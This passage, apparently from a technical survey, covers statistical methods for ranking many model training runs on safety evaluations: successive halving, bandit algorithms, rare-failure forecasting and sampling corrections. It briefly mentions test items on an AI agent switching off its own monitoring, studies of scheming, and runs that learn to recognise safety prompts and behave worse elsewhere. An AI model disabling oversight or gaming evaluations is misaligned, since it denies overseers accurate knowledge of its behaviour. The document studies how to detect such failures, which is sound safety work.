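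Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, extended the analysis to measurements that needn't be random draws, such as the score of a partly trained model. In one of their examples, K candidates have evenly spaced final scores, and halving needs a budget of about 4K·log₂(K), while equal testing needs about K² in the same units. For 64 candidates, halving needs 1,536 and equal testing 4,096. For 1,000 candidates, halving needs about 40,000 and equal testing a million, so halving helps more when there are more runs to screen. They also proved an upper limit on halving's regret, but it is at least log₂(K) times the limit for equal testing, or at least six times for 64 runs, which is not very reassuring.

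The guarantee for finding the single best run requires too many responses to use directly. If the failure rates of 64 runs are spaced 0.4 points apart, the bound ensures a 95 percent chance of success only after about 35 million responses. Most of these would go towards distinguishing a run that fails 4.0 percent of the time from one that fails 4.4 percent, and few developers need to know which is better.

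*Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) therefore analysed how likely halving is to return a run within some distance ε of the best. In its formula, only runs more than ε behind the best count as rivals, and having several good runs makes the problem easier because any of them will do. In the example with steps of 0.4 points, accepting any run within 2 points of the best reduces the measure of difficulty from 125,000 to about 4,050. The algorithm doesn't need to know ε, so the developer gets this benefit without choosing a tolerance in advance. This is a better argument for screening with halving than the original theorem, because developers care about selection regret.

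### How hard to cut

A developer with a fixed budget can test many runs lightly or a few runs well, and neither is always better. Light testing works if a few items are enough to identify the bad runs. Otherwise it discards good ones. An older algorithm, successive rejects, drops only one run per round. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) treats it and halving as two cases of one general scheme. With 64 runs, successive rejects needs 63 rounds of testing, and the developer has to wait for the results of each round before starting the next.

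*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) hedges by running successive halving several times. Each repetition, or bracket, has about the same total budget but starts with a different number of candidates. The most aggressive bracket starts with many candidates and a small test, and the mildest gives a few candidates the full test from the start. For the 64 runs, with a quarter kept at each cut, the brackets look like this.

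| Bracket | Runs tested on 50 items | On 200 items | On 800 items | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 64 | 16 | 4 | 9,600 |
| Medium | none | 24 | 6 | 9,600 |
| No early cut | none | none | 12 | 9,600 |

If 50 items turn out to be misleading, the other two brackets still work. The total is 28,800 responses, three times as many as halving alone uses and a little over half as many as testing everything.

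The hedge is weaker for a developer with a fixed set of finished runs than in the setting Li and colleagues had in mind. Hyperband draws new configurations for each bracket from an unlimited supply, aiming to find a good one. A developer with 64 existing runs has to fill the milder brackets at random, and there is only about a 50% chance that at least one of them contains the best run. Hyperband also returns the candidate with the best score seen at any budget, which is a bad rule when the budget is a number of test items. A run with no failures on 50 items would beat one with 20 failures on 800, although the evidence for the second run is much stronger. The developer should choose only among runs that have been evaluated on the full test.

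Li and colleagues recommend using most of the budget on one bracket if past experience shows which works best. A developer who has fully tested an earlier set of runs can find out which bracket works best by trying different cuts on the stored answers, without running any model again.

### Items per run and training steps per run

Halving can limit either evaluation or training. A developer can train every run to the end and vary how many items each one answers, as in the 64-run example, or stop the weaker runs partway through training, which raises its own problems for safety scores. The difference matters because most of the impressive results in this literature come from the second method. In one experiment, Jamieson and Talwalkar compared 64 configurations of a film-recommendation model, and training them all equally took two to eight times longer than halving to reach a given error.

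The number of items is easier to analyse as a resource than training time. Li and colleagues point out that a random sample of items gives an unbiased estimate of the score on the whole set, and the error of that estimate shrinks at a known rate. A partly trained model's score may stay flat for a long time and then improve, and Jamieson and Talwalkar note that without a known rate of convergence nobody can rule a candidate out with certainty. The known rate for items holds only if the developer draws them at random from the full set, so it no longer applies if the developer runs the fastest items first.

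### The same items for every run

Part of the error cancels when runs answer the same items, and the reduction can be large. Suppose run A fails 40 of 800 items and run B fails 56, a difference of 2 percentage points. If they had answered separate random sets of 800 items, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

If the two runs answered the same items, the developer can compare them item by item. Suppose both runs fail the same 30 items, only A fails another 10, and only B fails another 26. The order depends only on the 36 items that one run fails and the other passes. The standard error of the difference is now about 0.75 points, and the gap is more than two and a half times that. Getting the same precision from separate sets would take about two and a half times as many items. The gain grows with the overlap between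 the runs' failures, which is probably greater for sibling runs than for models from different developers.

When grading is the main expense, for instance because people have to read long transcripts, the items on which runs disagree are also the ones worth grading. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case, Select-LLM. Every candidate first answers every query. The software then repeatedly selects the query on which the most promising candidates' answers differ most, has it graded, and updates its estimate of which candidate is best. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, it found the best model with up to 81.8 percent fewer graded queries than the strongest alternative. It doesn't reduce the number of responses the models must generate, so it suits short prompts with difficult grading better than long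 simulations that an automatic check can score.

Select-LLM measures disagreement by text similarity. It might count two refusals in different words as disagreement even though they are equally safe, so a developer would need a similarity measure that reflects the behaviour being tested.

### Dropping a run only when the evidence separates it

Halving drops a fixed share of the runs at each rung, however close the scores are. The alternative is to drop a run only when a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains its true score, puts it clearly behind the leader.

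Huang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *ABC*, used this rule to choose among machine-learning configurations. ABC trains each configuration on a sample of the data and calculates upper and lower limits for the accuracy it would reach with all the data. It drops a configuration when its upper limit is no more than a chosen tolerance above the best lower limit, and gives the others more data. In one dataset, on flight delays, the configuration that was best with 2 million or more training examples had a flat learning curve between 32,000 and 128,000, so a simpler rule that stops when a curve levels off would have dropped it. ABC was tens to hundreds of times faster than training on all the data, and the configurations it returned were within 1 percent of the best accuracy.

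ABC is designed to limit the use of training data, and its intervals are less useful when test items are scarce. The lower limit of each interval subtracts a margin of √(ln(2n²/δ)/(2s)), where n is the number of configurations, s the number of test examples and δ the accepted risk of error. For 64 runs and a 5 percent risk, the margin is 35 points on 50 items and 8.7 points on 800. In the example with failure rates from 4.0 to 29.2 percent, a developer using these margins would drop no run after 50 items. Even after testing all 64 runs on all 800 items, the developer could separate only about 20 runs from the leader.

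The formula assumes the worst case, in which a run fails half its items. For runs that fail about 4 percent, an interval based on their actual variance would have a margin of roughly 3 points on 800 items, and intervals for paired differences would be narrower still. Even with these narrower intervals, confidence-based cutting tests nearly all the runs in full if they are close, though it rarely drops the best one. Halving has a predictable budget but carries some risk of dropping the best run.

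### Using what similar models did

A developer can also fill in some of the missing answers with predictions. A run that has so far failed the same items as another model will probably fail other items that model failed. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) lists three recent methods that combine such predictions with adaptive testing. TRIPLE adds a prediction of each candidate's final score to successive halving, SySRs adds the similarity between candidates' answers to successive rejects, and BanditEval predicts missing scores while choosing the next candidate to test.

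A wrong prediction can eliminate a good run. PULSE, a method from *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026), corrects for this. It builds on UCB-E, a bandit algorithm that doesn't work in rungs. After each batch of items, UCB-E gives every candidate an optimistic score, which is its average so far plus a margin that shrinks as the candidate answers more items. The candidate with the highest score gets the next batch, so clearly weak candidates soon stop receiving items.

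PULSE replaces the plain average with a better estimate. It describes each model and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts the chance of a correct answer from how well the two lists match. This is a more flexible version of the item response models described earlier. PULSE learns the items' numbers from models already tested and adjusts each new model's numbers as its answers arrive. To estimate a model's total, it adds the real scores on the items the model has answered to the predicted scores on the others. It also compares each new answer with its prediction for that item and uses the error to correct the total, which removes the bias on average even if the predictions are bad.

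Good predictions reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real scores. The variance falls by about half when ρ = 0.7, as it would with twice as many items, but by only 9 percent when ρ = 0.3. Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on about 2,200 models and six benchmarks. It needed up to 46 percent fewer responses than UCB-E to identify the best model 95 percent of the time.

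Nobody knows how well this would work for sibling runs. Siblings behave alike on most items, so predictions from one to another should usually be accurate. But the developer wants to know about the few items on which they differ, where predictions based on shared behaviour are least useful. PULSE also gives different candidates different random items, so it loses the benefit of pairing and has to recover it through the predictions.

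### Results with language models

Staged testing works well in the published experiments on language models, though their candidates usually differ more than sibling runs would. The closest case is a study of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen base model. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) needed to find the best adapter for each of many tasks. They used successive halving on small validation sets instead of testing every adapter fully, which cut the computation by more than half.

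The 48 adapters in Dhasade and colleagues' main experiment all extended the same base model, as sibling runs do. But they trained each adapter for a different task, and most adapters are good at only a few tasks. The gaps between the best adapter and the others are therefore probably wide, which is when halving works best. Runs that differ in learning rate and data mixture may not have such obvious losers.

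The largest savings come from GittinsEval, which Xie and colleagues proposed in September 2026. It gives each candidate a Gittins index, which is how good a guaranteed alternative would have to be before testing that candidate further was no longer worthwhile. The index is high if the candidate's scores so far are good, if they are still uncertain, or if testing it is cheap. The developer always tests the candidate with the highest index next, and stops when that candidate has already been fully tested.

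Xie and colleagues tried GittinsEval on stored answers to tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and on AlpacaEval, which scores how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. It often picked a candidate very close to the best after 1 to 2 percent of the full testing, and its stopping rule usually ended testing at 1 to 10 percent. On the mathematics test, with 122 candidates and 1,000 items, 1 to 2 percent is an average of 10 to 20 items per candidate, although the leaders get many more.

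The candidates in that study were combinations of a model, a prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Some of the models were much weaker than others, and a few items are enough to eliminate models like that. GittinsEval also treats the candidates as independent, and Xie and colleagues leave using the similarities between them to future work.

These studies scored accuracy, the quality of text or a judge's preference, not safety. On those measures, even good models fail often enough for a small sample to show a difference. Staged testing should also work on a safety benchmark where runs fail 5 or 20 percent of the items, since the statistics are the same. But if most runs fail none of the first 50 items, the first cut among them is random.

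### When neighbouring rungs disagree

Every method of this kind relies on a run's rank in a small test being a fair guide to its rank in the next, larger one. Franceschi and colleagues say the partial measurement should approximate the full one better as the budget grows. They report that configurations rank fairly consistently across different amounts of training data, but that doesn't settle whether runs would rank similarly on a few safety items and on many.

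One reason for disagreement is chance. Suppose the 64 runs are much closer together than in the earlier example, with true failure rates from 4.0 to 10.3 percent in steps of 0.1. Cutting them to 16 after a first test on 50 items then keeps the best run only a little more than half the time, down from 95 percent. This does limited harm, because the survivors will almost certainly include at least one of the next five runs, which are all within half a percentage point of the best.

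The second reason is that the early items may test something different from the later ones, and then the damage can be large. Suppose a suite has 600 direct harmful requests and 200 simulations in which the model works as an agent. The requests take much less computation, so the developer uses 50 of them for the first rung. Run A fails 6 percent of the requests and 2 percent of the simulations, for an overall rate of 5 percent. Twenty other runs refuse direct requests more reliably but behave worse as agents, failing 2 percent of the requests and 20 percent of the simulations, for an overall rate of 6.5 percent. The remaining 43 runs are far worse at both.

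Run A is the best of the 64 on the full suite, but the first rung tests only requests. Twenty other runs do better on those, and only 16 runs advance. Run A still gets through about one time in four, because 50 items are few enough for luck to matter. If the developer uses 500 requests instead of 50, run A almost never gets through. Adding items reduces the effect of chance, but if they are the wrong items, it makes a wrong ranking more certain.

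The developer would not notice the mistake, because run A would have no score on the full suite to compare with the finalists'. The full test would accurately show that all four finalists do well on the requests and badly on the simulations. The developer would then conclude that this recipe tends to produce unsafe agents, even though run A was ten times less likely to fail as an agent.

### Milder cuts and second chances

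Drawing each rung's items at random from the whole suite avoids the second problem. On 50 random items from the suite above, run A would fail 2.5 on average, and each of its 20 rivals 3.25. The order is now right, though the gap is small. About 12 of the 50 items would be simulations, which a developer would be tempted to leave out because of their cost.

The usual way to reduce the risk of dropping the best run by chance is to keep more runs at a cut, and this helps most where the risk is greatest. In the first 64-run example, that was the second cut, although developers often worry most about the first because its test is the smallest. Keeping eight runs instead of four after the second rung lowers the chance of dropping the best run there from about one in six to about one in a hundred. The last rung then takes 6,400 responses instead of 3,200, which raises the total from 9,600 to 12,800,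 still a quarter of what testing every run on the full suite takes.

Another remedy is to readmit some of the dropped runs at random, mainly to check the cut. Giving four of the 48 runs dropped at the first rung the 200 items of the second adds only 800 responses. If the readmitted runs do about as well as the survivors on the larger test, the small test carried little information, and the developer should go back and test more runs. Readmission is unlikely to recover the best run, because even if that run was among the 48, the chance of picking it is only 8 percent.

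That comparison needs care because a dropped run's score is biased. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that, under successive halving, the average score of a run that doesn't win tends to be lower than its true average. A run with bad luck on the first rung is dropped, so no later items correct its score. The developer should therefore expect readmitted runs to improve somewhat even when the cut was sound, and should compare them with the survivors on new items only.

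A less strict option is to stop testing dropped runs but keep them eligible. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) includes a version of halving in which a dropped candidate can still win at the end if its estimated score beats those of the candidates that stayed. This helps when the survivors turn out worse than they first looked. It wouldn't have helped run A, whose only score came from the direct requests, where it did worse than its rivals. For a safety decision, the developer would still have to run the full suite on such a candidate before choosing it.

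## The view that subsets fail on rare behaviours

In the previous section's examples, every run failed at least 4 percent of the items, so even a 50-item test usually found a few failures. Some of the behaviours developers most want to avoid are much rarer. A model might give usable instructions for a weapon once in several thousand attempts, or sabotage a task once in a hundred thousand. A test small enough to run on every candidate will almost never show such behaviour, so a developer who relies on it ranks the runs only by their common failures.

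### Two runs that look the same

Suppose run A misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and run B on one in 1,000. Over a million prompts, A would misbehave about 100 times and B about 1,000 times. But on a test of 200 random prompts, A has a 98 percent chance of showing no failures and B has an 82 percent chance. About 80 percent of the time, both runs get a perfect score and the developer has no basis for choosing between them.

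A perfect score rules out high failure rates. A run that fails 1.5 percent of the time passes all 200 prompts only about one time in twenty, so a developer who sees no failures can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1.5 percent. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. The limit at 200 prompts is 15 times run B's failure rate and 150 times run A's.

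Published evaluations have the same limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of training against scheming in which one kind of failure never occurred in 2,800 trials. The true rate could still be as high as one in 900.

The developer needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing run B fail at least once, and about 30,000 for the same chance with run A. With 3,000 prompts each, run B shows more failures than run A about 90 percent of the time, so the ranking is usually correct. But giving 3,000 prompts to each of 64 runs requires 192,000 responses, 60 times as many as the first rung in the earlier halving example.

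### What a small first rung does

Suppose that half of those 64 runs share run B's behaviour. A first rung of 50 prompts has only a 5 percent chance of revealing it in any one of them, so it exposes one or two of the 32. Even if the developer dropped every run that showed the behaviour, 49 percent of the remaining runs would still have it. Halving is less strict, because it ranks runs by their total failures and counts a rare, serious failure the same as an ordinary one.

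Later rungs detect the behaviour more often, but they still miss it too often. A test of 200 prompts reveals it 18 percent of the time, and a test of 800 reveals it 55 percent of the time. If 800 prompts are the whole suite, even the last rung misses the behaviour almost half the time. So the objection applies to many full suites as well as to their subsets, and retesting the surviving runs on a suite of this size doesn't answer it.

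The cut can also make the behaviour more common among the remaining runs, if runs that have it do well on ordinary items. This could happen if training on familiar safety prompts taught a run to recognise them, so that it behaved well on those and worse elsewhere. Suppose 16 of the 64 runs have the rare behaviour and fail 4 percent of ordinary items, while the other 48 don't have it and fail 8 percent. If the developer keeps the best 16 runs after 50 items, about half of those kept will have the behaviour, up from a quarter. Larger rungs increase that share further, as long as they measure the ordinary failure rate better than the rare one.

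### Items that almost every run passes

Methods for building subsets also lose rare failures, because they begin by discarding items on which models hardly differ. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped every item whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less across their calibration models. If a share p of the models fails an item, the variance is p(1 − p). An item that one model in a hundred fails has a variance of 0.0099, so this rule removes it.

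The rule did no harm in their own study. They calibrated on at most 72 models, few enough that a single failure lifts an item over the threshold, so the rule removed only items with the same result for every model. But a developer who applied it to 100 or more earlier runs would also lose every item that exactly one run had failed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed only items without valid answers or without any variation, 188 in all.

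An item that only one run fails is unlikely to be chosen even if it survives the filter. If a run passes an item 99 percent of the time, the item provides about 1/25 as much Fisher information for that run as an equally discriminating item that the run passes half the time. DISCO and anchor points would probably leave out the item that only one run fails too, because almost every run passes it.

These choices are a poor way to look for danger, though they are sensible if the aim is only to reproduce the full ranking, since an item that only one run fails changes one score by one item. Suppose 10 of a suite's 800 items test whether an AI agent switches off its own monitoring, and every earlier run has passed them all. A new run that fails all ten loses only 1.25 percentage points on the full suite, and nothing on a subset that leaves them out. Leaving them out would hardly change the rank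 correlation between subset and suite.

The developer can fix this by putting such items back and requiring every run to pass them. Testing 64 runs on ten items takes only 640 responses. The fix works when few runs have the behaviour but those runs show it reliably. It doesn't help with a run that misbehaves only once in 1,000 responses to the same prompt.

### Failures hidden inside a single prompt

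Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A benchmark that records one answer per prompt can't distinguish an elicitation probability of zero from a probability of 1 percent.

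In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often testing a single answer per request misses harmful behaviour. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get around the models' training. For each request, they took one answer by having the model always choose its most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

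| Model | One most-likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |

Angell and colleagues warn that sampling more answers can change which model looks safer. They report that the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, and to more requests after that. Yet the table shows that a single answer per request put the five models in nearly the right order, with only Qwen and the larger Llama tied. Some of that was luck, since one of Olmo and Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request and the other to three.

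The right-hand column may matter to a persistent user who tries 10,000 times, but most harm in ordinary use depends on the average rate, and sampling each prompt a few times can be enough to estimate that. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench on Qwen 2.5 7B, first with five answers per prompt and then with 150. The share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, while the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. The extra 145 answers per prompt therefore help a developer a lot in finding which prompts can go wrong, but add little to a ranking of runs by average rate.

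Grading errors also matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 500. Runs A and B would then appear to fail 0.21 and 0.30 percent of the time, so B would seem to fail less than one and a half times as often as A when it actually fails ten times as often. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with a human reader on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 80 percent. For rare behaviours, a person would need to check the flagged answers before the developer used them to rank runs.

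### Forecasting the worst prompt from near misses

If elicitation probabilities vary smoothly from prompt to prompt, a developer may be able to learn about failures that haven't happened from prompts that came close to producing them. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned this idea into a forecast. Given a modest evaluation set of m prompts, it predicts the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number n of prompts in deployment. Their procedure, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, works as follows:

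1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each evaluation prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). A higher score means a riskier prompt, and the formula spreads out very small probabilities so that they can be compared.
3. Rank the scores and assign each a survival probability S, which is the share of prompts that score higher. For the highest of m scores, S is about 1/m, and for the tenth highest it is about 10/m.
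4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. The largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of three families of distributions. In one, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the survival probability is almost linear in the tail.

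Suppose a developer tests 900 prompts, and the fitted line puts the tenth-highest elicitation probability at one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the highest at one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as prompts become ten times rarer. Under the method's assumptions, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.25 at 9,000 prompts and 1.69 at 90,000. The forecast for the worst of 90,000 prompts is 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2 percent, even though asking each of the original 900 prompts once would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

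Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, so they could compare the forecasts with a real worst case. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sizes, 72 percent were. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

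In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. This measure leaves out every other way of writing the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and the forecasts remained accurate. However, that method requires at least a million answers per model, which is far too many for screening.

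The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens if users find new kinds of request. The line also depends on only ten points, so a different draw of evaluation prompts can change its slope, and the error grows the further the line is extended.

### Could a forecast rank training runs?

A forecast would be attractive for screening because it can separate runs that all show zero failures. Jones and colleagues didn't test this use. In their closest test, the forecast had to choose which of two models for writing attack prompts would find the more effective attack on the same budget. It picked the right one 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more common winner. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79 percent of the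 time. This makes the forecast a weak tool for picking the best of several similar runs, although it might help to discard the worst.

A forecast that was wrong by the same factor for every run would still rank them correctly, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found errors that varied greatly between models. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, and both extremes came from the Gemma 3 family.

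Forecast errors can reverse a ranking when they differ greatly between runs. Suppose the worst prompt for one run has an elicitation probability of 10 percent, which the forecast underestimates by a factor of 246, and the worst prompt for another has a probability of 1 percent, underestimated by a factor of 5. The forecasts are then about 0.04 and 0.2 percent, so the first run appears about five times safer than the second, although it is actually ten times riskier.

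This is a harsh test for the forecasts, because Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to only 44 prompts and the models differed greatly in size. Sibling runs may have tails of similar shape, so more of the error would cancel, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Schwarzer and Niekum also explain where the errors come from. Fitting a line to the ten highest points tends to make the forecast slightly too high, by a similar amount for every model relative to the spread of its scores. If the true curve bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most serious underestimates occur when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a set of 44 evaluation prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 deployment prompts usually contained at least one. Fitting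 a better line to the same points wouldn't have helped, because the model's responses to ordinary prompts didn't indicate how it would respond to these attacks.

Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in their main language-model experiment. But a model with an accurate forecast can still be unsafe. When they trained without a rule that stopped the risk from rising, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts failed differently, because many of the trained models' replies were mostly asterisks.

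A developer with sibling runs might do better to skip the extrapolation, calculate the probability that each run produces the same harmful sentence on the same 900 prompts, and compare the runs prompt by prompt. This takes about 58,000 short calculations for 64 runs and, unlike pass-or-fail results, can show a difference when no run has failed. But it measures only one sentence per prompt, and none of these papers tests whether it ranks runs in the same order as their real failure rates.

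### Making rare failures common

Researchers in 2026 have mostly sampled from a less safe version of the model instead, then corrected for the change. Angell and colleagues made the less safe version by steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They then used importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, divided by how likely the altered model was.

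Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, and the estimated rate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about that size from 500 samples, and overall needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

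The correction works only for failures that the altered model actually produces. A comment on a post by Pernice and Aranguri (2026), *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, gives an example. Suppose a model calls users a buffoon once in 100,000 replies and a numbskull once in a million. If the altered, less safe version almost always says "numbskull", the sample will contain hardly any replies with "buffoon", and the estimated rate of insults will be about ten times too low.

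Pernice and Aranguri use a different correction. They blend the word probabilities of a model and its less safe version in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend back to the unblended model. On Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate followed a nearly straight line. Their method identified which requests the model would eventually comply with as well as direct sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer answers.

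ALE, from Reichherzer and colleagues, is the method that comes closest to comparing sibling runs. It uses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a secure comparison of two secret codes instead of a simple one that can leak information through timing. Typically, neither model failed in 2,000 answers, so a developer couldn't tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand answers to settle the question by counting failures directly.

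ALE reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each word, then continues past the base model in the same direction until the failure becomes common. A preliminary scan, which needs no grading, determines where along this path to measure. In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at that point. ALE uses the word probabilities of those 124 answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes along the path, and extends the trend back to the base and fine-tuned models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting, including rates of a few in 100,000.

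For short pieces of code, the ALE estimates typically scattered around the true value by a factor of 1.8, which is precise enough to rank runs with very different failure rates. If the errors of two runs are independent, ALE would almost always rank them correctly when one fails ten times as often as the other, but only about 80 percent of the time when one fails twice as often. The evidence covers only one base model and short coding tasks. ALE requires the word probabilities of both models, which a developer has for its own runs.

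ALE still needs too many answers for a first rung. In the tests on short code, it used about 3,600 answers per case, including the scan. Applying it to 64 runs would take about 230,000 answers to cover one kind of failure on one prompt. Applying it to the last four runs would take about 14,000, which is feasible if the developer has a few specific failures in mind.

Other methods published in the same year don't use the less safe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift the budget towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in the failure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work without access to a model's internals. They move step by step towards prompts that cause more severe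 behaviour, while tracking how probable those prompts are. They estimated the chance of responses that use excessive computing resources with as few as 200 evaluations.

### Searching for failures instead of sampling at random

A developer who doesn't need an exact rate can look for failures where they are most likely. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the prompts that had failed within five answers, and used it to rank the prompts that hadn't failed yet. With Qwen, the top tenth of that ranking contained 25.4 percent of the hidden failures that turned up in 150 answers, about two and a half times as many as a random tenth would. Ranking prompts by similarity in meaning to the ones that had already failed worked almost as well. With Gemma 3n E4B, a model that fails much less often, the top tenth contained 18.7 percent.

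Failures can be much more concentrated than that. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82 percent of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers' software identified the values linked to errors, tested them more often, and reweighted the results to estimate the overall error rate. It needed up to 156 times fewer responses than random testing for the same precision. Two models had error rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent, a difference that an ordinary benchmark wouldn't show. Harmful behaviour may not cluster as neatly as arithmetic errors, and a template with a few changeable values is much easier to search than open conversation.

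For fine-tuned models, the search for rare behaviours can start from what training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* amplifies the difference between two versions of a model so that rare side effects of training become frequent enough to notice. A behavioural audit is another way to search.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from measuring how often it occurs. Searching a run for an hour will turn up more failures than searching it for ten minutes, so the counts are comparable only if each run gets the same effort. A better use of the search is to collect the prompts that made any run fail and give all of them to every finalist. The developer should sample fresh answers from every finalist, including the run that first failed on a prompt, because counting the failure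 that put the prompt on the list would bias the comparison against that run.

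## The view that choosing by a proxy wears the proxy out

Even a test without blind spots for rare behaviour can mislead a developer who runs it on 150 models and keeps the best. Part of any winning score is luck, which a retest on new items removes. Another part can come from habits that raise the score on that test without making the model safer elsewhere, and a retest on new items from the same test does not remove it. Critics of selection by proxy argue that both parts grow as a developer compares more runs, which makes the top score weaker evidence of safety.

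### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose 150 runs would each pass exactly 90 percent of a very large pool of items, and a developer tests each run on 200 random items from it. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.12 percentage points. The highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should be near 90 + 2.65 × 2.12 = 95.6 percent. An exact calculation gives 95.2 percent, because scores this close to 100 spread a little less upwards than downwards. On 200 new items, the winning run would average 90 percent.

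This bias is the winner's curse. It grows slowly as the number of runs increases. The best score would be about 93.1 percent with 10 runs and 96.1 percent with 1,000. The bias shrinks faster as the number of items increases. If each of the 150 runs answered 2,000 items, the best score would be about 91.8 percent.

In this example all the runs are equally good, so luck doesn't make the developer's choice worse. It does harm when the developer also uses the winning score for something else, such as a gate that requires 95 percent. The winner would often pass that gate although no run is good enough to. When the runs do differ, luck can also lead the developer to choose a worse one.

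The standard correction pulls each score towards the average of all the runs:

corrected score = m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here x is the run's measured score, m is the average score, σ is the standard error of one score, and τ is the standard deviation of the runs' true quality. The developer can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the measured scores. In the example the scores vary no more than chance would produce, so τ² and w are both zero, and every corrected score is 90 percent. If the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 2.12, about half of their variance would come from differences in true quality. The best of 150 would then score about 98 percent, and the correction would lower it to about 94.

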